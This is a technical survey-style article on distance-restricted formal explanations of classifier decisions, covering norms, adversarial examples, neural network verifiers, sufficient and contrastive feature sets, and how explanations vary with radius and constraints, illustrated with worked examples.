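# Distance-restricted formal explanations and adversarial robustness

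## Background: adversarial examples, verifiers and explanations by sufficient features

A distance-restricted explanation of a machine-learning classifier's decision is a set of input features that, when held at their current values, provably keep the decision unchanged for every input within a chosen distance of the original. The idea combines two lines of research. Work on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier puts in a different class, led to verifiers, programs that can prove an input has none nearby. Researchers who wanted explanations that come with a proof defined an explanation as a set of features sufficient to force the decision.

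### Classifiers and distances

A classifier is a function, written κ here, that takes a list of feature values and returns one class from a finite set. The features of a greyscale image are its pixels; those of a loan application might be income and age. A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the largest logit.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a classifier small enough to check by hand, with three real-valued features and two classes. It returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The input to explain is v = (1, 1, 1), which is in class 1 because 0 < 1 < 2 and 4 ≥ 2.

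The distance between v and another input depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The input x = (1, 4, 5) differs from v by 0, 3 and 4 in its three features.

| Norm | Rule | Distance from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| l₀ | Count the features that differ | 2 |
| l₁ | Add up the absolute differences | 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 |
| l₂ | Square the differences, add them, take the root | √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5 |
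| l∞ | Take the largest absolute difference | 4 |

Work on verification mostly uses the l∞ norm. A radius of 0.1 then allows every pixel of an image to change by up to 0.1 at the same time, so the allowed inputs form a box around the original.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example for v at radius ε is an input x whose distance from v is at most ε and for which κ(x) ≠ κ(v). In the small classifier, the point (0, 1, 1) is an adversarial example under l₁ with radius 1, because it lies exactly one unit from v and x₁ = 0 is outside the range that class 1 requires.

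A classifier is locally robust at v when no adversarial example exists within the given radius of v. The small classifier is locally robust at (1, 1, 1) for every l₁ radius up to 1/2. The condition 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃ is most sensitive to x₁, and it still holds, with equality, when x₁ alone falls to 1/2. Under l∞ the limit falls to 1/3, because all three features can change by the full radius at once. At that limit, x₁ can drop to 2/3 while x₂ and x₃ rise to 4/3, which makes both sides equal to 8/3. A radius therefore means little without its norm. Local robustness also concerns only one input, so a proof for one photograph does not carry over to another.

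### What a verifier does

An attack program searches for adversarial examples, but one may still exist even if the search finds none. A verifier also tries to prove that there are none. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a verifier as a function with three possible outputs: 1 for a proof of local robustness, −1 for an adversarial example, and 0 for an inconclusive run.

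Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the sign of the number entering every ReLU were known, the network would reduce to a linear function and the question would be easy, but many of those signs vary across a region of inputs.

The verifier first works through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value over the region of allowed inputs. This gives a lower bound on the margin, the gap between the logit of the current class and the largest logit of any other class. If that bound is positive, the network assigns the current class to every input in the region and the proof is complete. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds are conservative and the true minimum margin may well be larger.

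Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give a toy network on which the bounds fail and a single split repairs them. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −2 to 2. One ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ and the other receives −x₁ − x₂. The output is

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

and the task is to prove that y > −5. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 4, and simple interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −8. That is too loose. To reach −8 both ReLUs would have to output 4 at once, which cannot happen, because the numbers entering them have opposite signs.

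So the verifier splits the problem on the sign of x₁ + x₂. Where the sum is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs 0, the first outputs at most 4, and y ≥ −4. Where the sum is negative, the two ReLUs swap roles and again y ≥ −4. Both halves satisfy y > −5, which proves the property for the whole region. If the bound on a half is still too loose, the verifier splits that half again on another ReLU. Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound.

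The order in which a verifier splits on ReLUs matters a good deal. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, show this on a network with two ReLUs, one receiving 2x₁ and the other x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is never negative. The verifier must determine whether the output, −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can be −0.5 or below. If it splits on the first ReLU, it can discard the half where 2x₁ ≤ 0, because the second ReLU must also output zero there, making the network's output 0. If it splits on the second ReLU, it can discard neither half, because both contain inputs that bring the output to −0.5 or below, and in the half where x₁ is less than x₂ the sign of the first ReLU's input is still undetermined. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of signs, so poor choices can slow verification considerably.

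A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete because there are only finitely many splits to make. In practice, users set a timeout, so a verifier that is complete in theory often stops without an answer. Wrong answers are much worse than inconclusive ones, and the scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounding on graphics processors with branch and bound.

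Many verification algorithms are sound only if the network is computed with exact real numbers, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the boundary between two classes may be classified differently depending on the software that runs the network. They fixed one software version for the 2026 competition, which makes such cases reproducible but does not eliminate them.

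### Explanations by sufficient features

A proof of local robustness covers all the features together and gives no hint of which ones the decision rests on. For that, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed to look for features that make all the others irrelevant. Write c for the class of v. A set X of features is sufficient for the decision, with no limit on distance, if

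for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

They defined an explanation as a minimal set of this kind, one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. They called it a prime-implicant explanation, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, calls it a sufficient reason, and much of the later literature calls it an abductive explanation.

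Their main example is a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four. Work experience and good grades are sufficient for that decision, since the classifier admits anyone with both, whatever the other two values are. Two sets of three features are also sufficient and minimal, though larger than the pair: work experience, first-time application and exam; and first-time application, exam and grades. One decision can have several correct explanations of different lengths, and a user who sees just one may not suspect that others exist.

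Shih and colleagues found their explanations by compiling the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that tests features one after another until it reaches a yes or a no. Such diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the compilation and extended the idea to neural networks. They translated the network into a set of constraints and repeatedly used a general-purpose solver to check whether any input with certain features fixed could receive a different class. If none can, the fixed features are sufficient. These explanations are named after abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it.

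The two groups also tried their methods on the same record of a United States congressman's 16 votes. For the Bayesian classifier, the shortest explanations of the label "Republican" contained 9 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained explanations of 3 to 5 votes. An explanation describes a particular classifier, and another classifier that gives the same label can rely on different features.

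### The contrast with LIME and Anchors

Most explanation tools in use when this work began were heuristic. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced two of the best known, LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018. LIME samples inputs near the one being explained, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. The features that weigh most in the simple model serve as the explanation. Many variants have followed. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists some that concentrate on samples near the decision boundary and one that estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. All of them check the classifier only on the inputs they sample.

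Anchors comes closer to the idea of a sufficient set. An anchor is a rule, such as a set of fixed features, under which the prediction very probably stays the same. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines a rule's precision as the probability that the classifier returns the original class for a random input that satisfies the rule. An early version of Anchors, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), aimed for a precision of about 95 percent. A sufficient set always has a precision of 100 percent. Both tools are attractive in practice because they need only the classifier's outputs, whereas the exact methods need a description of its internals that a solver can work with.

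In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested how often the heuristic explanations fail as guarantees. They used boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. For each explanation, a solver searched for an input that matched the explanation but received a different class.

| Dataset (features) | LIME explanations that fail | Anchors explanations that fail | Mean size, Anchors | Mean size, exact and minimal |
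|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

In a small animal dataset, the classifier labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explains the label by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. The classifier labels a toad in the same dataset an amphibian, although it shares these four features, so they are not sufficient for the reptile label. The exact explanation has six features, including a tail and no legs.

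The test behind these percentages is strict. It counts an explanation as a failure if there is one counterexample anywhere in the input space, even if the rule holds for nearly every realistic input, whereas the precision measure requires only that the rule hold with high probability. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test by citing the Anchors paper's own statement that changes to the remaining features "do not matter". This is a fairer objection to the wording than to the method. Many of the counterexamples may also be inputs that could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated the test on several kinds of classifier, then added background knowledge to exclude impossible combinations of feature values. Without that knowledge, fewer than 20 percent of the explanations were correct for several pairings of tool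 and classifier. With it, the figure was mostly above 60 percent for Anchors and above 40 percent for LIME. The heuristic tools are therefore better than the 2019 table suggests, but they still offer no guarantee, and a user cannot tell from the output which explanations are wrong.

Exact methods remove that doubt by construction. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares exact explanations with Anchors on linear classifiers that may decline to answer. It compares only speed and length, because the fidelity of exact explanations is guaranteed. One drawback of exact explanations is their length, shown in the last two columns of the table. On the German credit data, they are about four times as long as those from Anchors.

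### Why researchers added a distance limit

An unrestricted explanation has to hold for every possible input. For images, this includes inputs with arbitrary noise in every pixel outside the explanation, so the explanation may have to fix a great many pixels. For the small classifier at the start of this section, the only explanation for (1, 1, 1) with no distance limit is all three features. Fixing only the first feature is not enough, since (1, 4, 5) has the same first feature but falls in class 0. If the first feature is free, it can leave the range from 0 to 2.

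Early measurements on neural networks show the same thing at a larger scale. On tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, Ignatiev and colleagues obtained minimal explanations that kept 60.5 percent of the features on average. They also trained networks to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel MNIST images. The average explanation there kept 63.92 percent of the pixels, or about 500, which is too many for a person to make much use of.

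La Malfa and colleagues took the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" and let the numerical representation of each word outside the explanation move by no more than 0.1. The smallest explanation was still the entire review. Removing the limit can only add inputs that the explanation must rule out, so the unrestricted explanation is also the entire review.

Explanations are often large, but not always. Darwiche describes a network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in 256-pixel images, where three white pixels were enough to guarantee the answer 0 regardless of the values of the other 253.

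Computation was the other obstacle. The networks in the 2018 experiments had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Even so, one minimal explanation for an MNIST image took about 53 seconds on average with the better type of solver, and the other type produced none within an hour. No solver found a smallest explanation for any MNIST image within an hour. Five years later, Huang and Marques-Silva still wrote that exact explanation was limited to networks with "a few tens of ReLU units". Verifiers for local robustness had meanwhile improved a great deal, but they check regions of limited radius, and unrestricted explanations are defined without a radius.

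A distance limit addresses both problems. It leaves fewer inputs to rule out, so fewer features may need fixing, and it lets a robustness verifier handle each solver query. *VeriX* (2022) applies the idea to image classifiers and credits it to La Malfa and colleagues, who used it for text classifiers in 2021. In the three-feature classifier, the limit makes the explanation smaller. Under l₁ with radius 1, fixing x₁ at 1 is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then be at most 3, and class 1 allows a sum of up to 4.

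## What a distance-restricted explanation is

The formula for an unrestricted sufficient set needs one added condition to become distance-restricted. As before, v is the input to explain and c is its class. Write ε for the radius and ‖x − v‖ for the distance between x and v under the chosen norm. A set X of features is sufficient within radius ε if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = c.

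The set X is sufficient if the classifier gives class c to every input that has the same values as v on the features in X and lies at most ε from v. The features in X are fixed, and the others are free to change within the radius ε. Only the free features contribute to the distance. Under l₁ and l₂, a larger change in one free feature leaves less room for changes in the others, while under l∞ each can change by up to ε regardless of the others.

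The set of all features is sufficient at any radius, because the only input that agrees with v on every feature is v itself. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the classifier is locally robust at v. *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, a 2024 conference paper by Izza, Huang and colleagues, counts the empty set as the only explanation of such a decision. *VeriX* treats the decision as having no valid explanation at that radius and recommends a larger radius. Both papers use the same formula and differ only on whether to call the empty set an explanation.

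Some networks output a number instead of a class, such as an estimate of an aircraft's position on a taxiway. For these networks, *VeriX* replaces the final condition with the requirement that the outputs for x and v differ by at most a tolerance δ. Setting δ to 0 gives the same definition as for classes.

### How large a radius each set can withstand

The classifier from the previous section has three features, so there are only eight sets of features to check. It returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Under the l∞ norm, each free feature can move by up to the radius ε. The inequality is closest to failing when x₁, if free, falls to 1 − ε and x₂ and x₃, if free, rise to 1 + ε. Substituting these values gives the largest radius at which each set is sufficient.

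| Fixed features | Inequality in the worst case | Sufficient up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4(1 − ε) ≥ 2(1 + ε) | ε = 1/3 |
| {2} or {3} | 4(1 − ε) ≥ 1 + (1 + ε) | ε = 0.4 |
| {2, 3} | 4(1 − ε) ≥ 2 | ε = 0.5 |
| {1} | 4 ≥ 2(1 + ε) | ε = 1 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 4 ≥ 1 + (1 + ε) | ε = 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 ≥ 2 | Every radius |

The other condition, 0 < x₁ < 2, does not affect the result here. It can fail only if x₁ is free and the radius is at least 1, and in that case the inequality has already failed.

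Fixing feature 1 alone protects the decision up to twice the radius that fixing features 2 and 3 together does. This is because x₁ has a coefficient of 4, so a drop in x₁ brings the decision as close to changing as a rise four times as large in either of the other features.

### Sufficient, minimal and smallest sets

Fixing another feature never adds inputs to check, so a sufficient set remains sufficient when it grows. Izza and colleagues state this as a proposition, and it holds in the table, where no set has a lower limit than any of its subsets. Sufficiency alone is therefore a weak requirement. At a radius of 0.45, five of the eight sets are sufficient, and three of them, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, are {1} with unnecessary additions.

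A distance-restricted explanation is therefore a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. At radius 0.45 there are two, {1} and {2, 3}. The second is minimal because neither feature 2 nor feature 3 is sufficient alone at radii above 0.4, but it isn't the smallest, since {1} has only one feature. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a classifier that behaves similarly. For one input, {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal explanations, but {2, 3} isn't what the paper calls "minimum".

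To test whether a sufficient set X is minimal, it is enough to check that removing any single feature leaves a set that is not sufficient. This works because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. If some smaller set inside X were sufficient, adding features back until only one was missing would give another sufficient set, and the test that removes that one feature would detect it. A set of 50 features therefore needs at most 50 tests, even though it contains about 10¹⁵ smaller sets.

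No comparable shortcut exists for smallest sets. A set, such as {2, 3} at 0.45, can pass all these tests while a shorter explanation exists among entirely different features. Most algorithms therefore return a minimal set and try to make it short, but don't guarantee that it is the shortest.

In their work on text, La Malfa and colleagues use a more general goal: they assign each word a positive weight and look for the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. This is a smallest set if all weights are equal, but it may not be if they differ. For example, at radius 0.45, if feature 1 has weight 3 and the others each have weight 1, {2, 3} has a lower total weight than {1}. The set with the lowest total weight is always minimal, since removing a superfluous feature would reduce the total.

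### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient set answers the question of why the classifier chose this class. One can also ask why it did not choose another, and the answer is a set of features whose freedom is enough to change the result. A set Y of features allows a change of class within radius ε if

there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. The features in Y are free and all the others are fixed, which is the reverse of how a sufficient set works.

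At radius 0.45 the example has two contrastive explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The set {1, 2} qualifies because lowering x₁ to 0.55 and raising x₂ to 1.45, with x₃ still at 1, puts the input in class 0. At that point 4x₁ is 2.2 and x₂ + x₃ is 2.45. Freeing feature 1 alone is not enough, because 4x₁ only falls to 2.2 while x₂ + x₃ stays at 2. Freeing feature 2 alone is not enough either, because x₂ + x₃ only rises to 2.45 while 4x₁ stays at 4.

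The table of limits already contains these answers. Freeing Y allows the class to change exactly when fixing everything else is not sufficient. For example, feature 1 alone can change the class once the radius exceeds 0.5, the limit for {2, 3}. When the classifier is locally robust, there is no contrastive explanation, because no change within the radius produces another class. In general, the complete list of minimal explanations determines the complete list of contrastive ones, and vice versa, through hitting-set duality.

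A contrastive explanation names features but gives no values for them. The values come from an adversarial example such as (0.55, 1.45, 1), which *VeriX* calls a counterfactual. The definition requires only that at least one combination of values for those features within the radius changes the class, so most changes to them may leave the class as it was.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) focused on these sets in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. Earlier work on neural networks had mainly studied sufficient sets.

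### The unrestricted definition as a special case

An explanation with no distance limit is a special case of a distance-restricted one, as Huang and Marques-Silva note. The l₀ norm counts changed features, so no input can be further from v than m, the number of features. If the norm is l₀ and the radius is m, every input satisfies the distance condition, which leaves the unrestricted definition. Anything proved about distance-restricted explanations for every norm and radius therefore also applies to the older, unrestricted kind.

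When feature values are bounded, a large enough radius in other norms also covers every input, which gives the unrestricted case. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, for example, an l∞ radius of 1 covers every possible image. In the three-feature example the values are unbounded, so no finite l∞ radius covers every input. Even so, for any radius above 2 the only explanation is {1, 2, 3}, the same as with no distance limit.

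A set of features that is sufficient without a distance limit is also sufficient at every radius. With the limit, some of its features may no longer be needed, and removing unneeded features one at a time leaves a distance-restricted explanation. So every unrestricted explanation contains a distance-restricted one, whatever the norm and radius.

### Who introduced the idea, and its names

Unrestricted explanations had several names before anyone limited the distance. One of them, "sufficient reason", comes from Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Gorji and Rubin equate it with a prime-implicant explanation in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021).

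La Malfa and colleagues published the first bounded version in 2021, for networks that classify the sentiment of short texts. The features are words, and the network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers called a sufficient set of words a "robust explanation" and one that minimizes a chosen objective function an "optimal robust explanation".

*VeriX* adopted the name in 2022 for image classifiers, but changed "optimal" from meaning a minimum-cost set of features to meaning a minimal one. The paper describes its aim as finding the smallest number of features, with every feature having the same cost, but its formal definition requires only that no feature can be removed. It calls this optimality "local" and the smallest set "globally optimal".

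Huang and Marques-Silva named the notion "distance-restricted" in 2023 and abbreviated it ε-AXp, where AXp stands for abductive explanation. They also stated explicitly how it relates to the unrestricted definition. Izza and colleagues extended that work a year later and shortened the name to dAXp. They begin their paragraph on related work with *VeriX* and do not mention the paper on text there, though *VeriX* describes its definition as closely following that paper, and Boumazouza and colleagues also cite it.

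| Source | Sufficient set | Minimal set | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | Robust explanation | No separate name | Optimal robust explanation, if all costs are equal |
| *VeriX* | Robust explanation | Optimal robust explanation | Globally optimal explanation |
| Huang and Marques-Silva | Weak ε-AXp | ε-AXp | No separate name |
| Izza and colleagues | dWAXp | dAXp | No separate name |
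| De Palma and colleagues | Robust explanation | Optimal explanation | No separate name |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | wAXp | Minimal explanation | Minimum explanation |

Two of these usages can mislead. The W or w in the abbreviations stands for "weak" and means only that the set need not be minimal. The guarantee is as strong as for a minimal set. Boumazouza and colleagues use plain "abductive explanation" for the distance-restricted kind, but in most earlier papers the term means an explanation with no distance limit.

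### How explanations change with the radius

The next table puts the limits calculated above in order of radius. Each range includes its upper end.

| Radius under l∞ | Minimal explanations | Contrastive explanations | Number of sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | The empty set | None | 8 |
| 1/3 to 0.4 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} | 7 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 5 |
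| 0.5 to 1 | {1} | {1} | 4 |
| 1 to 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | 3 |
| Above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 |

The values in the last column never rise, whatever the classifier. A set that is sufficient at radius 1 is also sufficient at 0.5, because every input within 0.5 is also within 1. Izza and colleagues prove this and the corresponding result for contrastive sets. If freeing some features allows a change of class at one radius, it also does so at every larger radius, because the larger radius still includes the same adversarial example.

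An explanation that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at any smaller radius, so the size of the smallest explanation never falls as the radius grows. In the example, it goes from 0 to 1, then to 2 and finally to 3.

The number of minimal explanations follows no such rule. It is 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 going down the table. Huang and Marques-Silva wrote in 2023 that this number is "non-decreasing with the distance". Their own example disproves this, but they worked it out only for l₁ and radius 1, where there is a single explanation and the error doesn't show. The proposition that follows the remark is correct, but it concerns all sets of features that allow the class to change when they are free to vary, whether or not those sets are minimal.

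Izza and colleagues dropped the claim about minimal explanations and gave two counterexamples showing that minimal explanations at one radius need not be minimal explanations at another. In the first, two features each take the values 0, 0.5 or 1, and the input is (1, 1). The classifier returns class 0 at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and class 1 everywhere else. Under l∞ with radius 0.5, the only adversarial example is (0.5, 0.5), which requires both features to change. Fixing either feature rules it out, so the minimal explanations are {1} and {2}. At radius 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also adversarial examples. Each requires only one feature to change, so both features must be fixed, and the only minimal explanation is {1, 2}.

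The second counterexample has three features and uses the l₁ norm. The input is (1, 1, 1). At radius 1 the adversarial examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5). Both change feature 2, so {2} is an explanation. So is {1, 3}, because each example also changes feature 1 or feature 3. At radius 1.5 there are two more adversarial examples, (−0.5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −0.5), which change only feature 1 or only feature 3. Fixing feature 2 does not rule these out, so {1, 3} is the only explanation left. Here the shorter explanation fails first, but in the running example the shorter explanation, {1}, still holds at a radius where {2, 3} fails. An explanation's length therefore does not predict whether it will hold at a larger radius.

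The revised paper also contains an error just before the proposition, where it states that neither the number of sufficient sets nor the number of contrastive sets, minimal or not, decreases as the radius grows. This is true of contrastive sets, but the proposition implies that the number of sufficient sets never increases, and the last column of the table shows it falling from 8 to 1.

A set becomes a minimal explanation at the radius where the last of its smaller subsets stops being sufficient, and it stops being one at the radius where it is no longer sufficient itself. For example, {2, 3} replaces {2} and {3} as a minimal explanation at radius 0.4 and remains one until 0.5. Each set has at most one such range, and the number of minimal explanations at any radius depends on how the ranges overlap.

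As the radius grows, a feature can disappear from all the explanations and later return, though a set cannot. Feature 2 belongs to an explanation at radius 0.45, to none at 0.8, and to one again at 1.5. A claim that a feature is irrelevant to a decision is therefore incomplete without the radius, and it may not hold at smaller or larger radii.

### The effect of the norm and of units

The same radius permits different changes under different norms. The next table gives the minimal explanations for the example at three radii.

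| Radius | l₀ | l₁ | l₂ | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | The empty set | The empty set | The empty set | {1}, {2, 3} |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | {1} | {1} | {1} |
| 1.5 | {1, 2, 3} | {1} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |

An input's l₁ distance from v is never less than its l₂ distance, which is never less than its l∞ distance. The fewest inputs therefore lie within a given radius under l₁, and a set that is sufficient under l∞ is also sufficient under l₁ and l₂ at the same radius. The distances can differ greatly when there are many features. For example, changing each pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 under l∞, 2.8 under l₂ and 78.4 under l₁.

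The l₀ column differs from the others because the l₀ norm counts the changed features, regardless of the size of each change. With a radius below 1, no feature may change. At radius 1, any one feature may take any value, and each of the three can change the class by itself, so the explanation must fix all three.

The norm also affects which sets can be explanations. Under l₁, the explanation in the example is the empty set up to radius 1/2, {1} up to radius 2, and {1, 2, 3} for larger radii, so {1, 2} is never an explanation. With feature 1 fixed, changing one other feature by the full radius does as much harm as splitting the radius between two, so fixing feature 2 as well doesn't help.

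Text requires a further choice about how to limit distance, because each feature is a word represented by many numbers. La Malfa and colleagues give every word its own ball of radius ε around its embedding. Under l∞ this is the same as using one radius for the whole input. Under l₂ it allows more change than a single radius, because each free word can move by the full ε regardless of how far the others move. In most of their experiments, they replaced the ball with the smallest box containing the embeddings of the k words closest to the original. A word with close neighbours therefore gets a smaller box than an isolated one.

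Using a single radius for all features assumes that their units are comparable. Suppose someone records the first feature of the example in units a tenth the size, so that its value is 10 instead of 1. The classifier makes the same decisions, but an l∞ radius of 3 now lets x₁ fall only from 1 to 0.7 in the old units. The explanation at radius 3 changes from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3}, because with features 2 and 3 fixed, 4x₁ is at least 2.8, which is more than 2. The change of units alone has removed the most influential feature from the explanation. Researchers usually rescale features to a common range first, as Huang and Marques-Silva did for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Rescaling makes the radius easier to interpret, but it still involves deciding how much change in one feature counts as equal to a given change in another.

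### Constraints on the allowed inputs

Some inputs within the radius may be impossible. A constraint excludes them by adding a condition to the formula, so that only inputs x that satisfy it need to keep the class c. Logically, this resembles reducing the radius, which also removes inputs from consideration. Boumazouza and colleagues imply this by defining explanations for any set of allowed inputs around v, usually a ball.

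Suppose that features 2 and 3 in the running example are always equal. Without this constraint, the only explanation at an l∞ radius of 3 is {1, 2, 3}. With it, there are two shorter explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, because fixing either feature 2 or feature 3 also fixes the other. The constraint also makes the contrastive explanations longer, with {2, 3} replacing {2} and {3}, because neither feature can change without the other.

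Gorji and Rubin prove the first effect for yes-or-no features without a distance limit, showing that every explanation that ignores the constraint contains one that accounts for it. Their example is a company that uses a classifier to shortlist computer science graduates by the courses they took. One student took probability and artificial intelligence but neither logic nor knowledge representation. Without constraints, the explanation for shortlisting this student is that they took probability and artificial intelligence and did not take logic. But at this university, probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence. Once the definition excludes students who took artificial intelligence without probability, the explanation no longer includes probability.

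*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* obtains such rules from the training data. In a small example based on census records, the explanation for a prediction of high income consists of education, occupation, marital status and relationship. A husband is always married in these records, so marital status can be dropped from the explanation. The paper also argues that constraints improve contrastive explanations, which without them may depend on a person who could not exist.

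The added explanations can include features that the classifier never uses. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The classifier's answer depends only on the first feature, and the combination (1, 0) is impossible. For the input (0, 0), the explanation without the constraint is the first feature. With the constraint, the second feature is also an explanation, because a 0 there forces a 0 in the first. It correctly guarantees the answer even though the classifier never uses it. They call such an explanation superfluous.

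The number of explanations can grow very fast when the features are constrained. In another of their examples, a classifier takes n yes-or-no features and returns the last one. The constraint is that the last feature equals 1 exactly when at least n/2 (rounded down) of the other features equal 1. For the input in which every feature is 1, the only explanation without the constraint is the last feature. With the constraint, any group of n/2 (rounded down) other features is also an explanation. For n = 11, there are 252 such groups of five, which makes 253 explanations in total.

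Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare the possible inputs each explanation covers, and to discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. In the example with n features, this leaves only the last feature. It would not choose between {1, 2} and {1, 3} when features 2 and 3 are always equal, because the two cover exactly the same inputs. Gorji and Rubin treat sets like these as equivalent and keep either one. They do not discard explanations with narrower coverage, because doing so can eliminate shorter ones. Cooper and Amgoud also find that taking constraints into account makes an explanation much harder to compute, so they propose checking only a sample of the possible inputs.

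## How explanations and adversarial examples determine each other

Contrastive explanations link adversarial examples to explanations. The link is indirect because an adversarial example is an input, whereas an explanation is a set of features. Each contrastive explanation has a corresponding adversarial example, and the hitting-set duality mentioned in the previous section lets us derive explanations from contrastive explanations.

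### From adversarial examples to contrastive explanations and back

The features that an adversarial example changes always contain a contrastive explanation. Suppose x is an adversarial example within radius ε of v, and let D be the set of features in which x differs from v. Allowing only the features in D to vary is enough to change the class, because x agrees with v on all the others. If D is not minimal, removing unneeded features one at a time leaves a contrastive explanation.

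In the other direction, let Y be a contrastive explanation. By definition, some input x within the radius agrees with v outside Y and has a different class, so x is an adversarial example. It also differs from v on every feature in Y. If x and v agreed on one of them, changing only the other features in Y could still change the class, so Y would not be minimal.

In the three-feature example, the input (0.55, 1.45, 1.45) is an adversarial example at an l∞ radius of 0.45, since 4x₁ is 2.2 and x₂ + x₃ is 2.9. It changes all three features, which include both contrastive explanations at that radius, {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

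Resetting features to their original values doesn't always reveal these smaller sets. The input (0.7, 1.45, 1.45) is also an adversarial example, because 2.8 is less than 2.9. Resetting any one of its features returns it to class 1, even though changing only the features in {1, 2} is enough if x₁ falls further, to 0.55. A program that starts from an adversarial example therefore has to query the verifier again to find which features it can fix.

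Izza and colleagues state the second direction more strongly than the definitions justify. They take any input x within the radius, whatever its class, and let D be the features in which it differs from v. Their proposition is that if freeing D allows the class to change, there is an adversarial example no further from v than x is. The input (0.99, 1.01, 1) is a counterexample under l∞. It is 0.01 from v, and freeing features 1 and 2 allows a change of class at radius 0.45, but there is no adversarial example within 1/3 of v. Huang and Marques-Silva had published the same claim a year earlier. It is true under l₀, because an adversarial example that changes only features in D cannot change more features than x does. Under the other norms, the definition guarantees only that the adversarial example lies within ε of v.

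### The fewest features that must change

Let k be the fewest features that any adversarial example within the radius changes. The smallest contrastive explanation also has k features. When an adversarial example changes k features, those features contain a contrastive explanation, so the smallest has at most k. It cannot have fewer, because every contrastive explanation comes with an adversarial example that changes exactly its features. With no distance limit, k is the l₀ distance from v to the nearest adversarial example.

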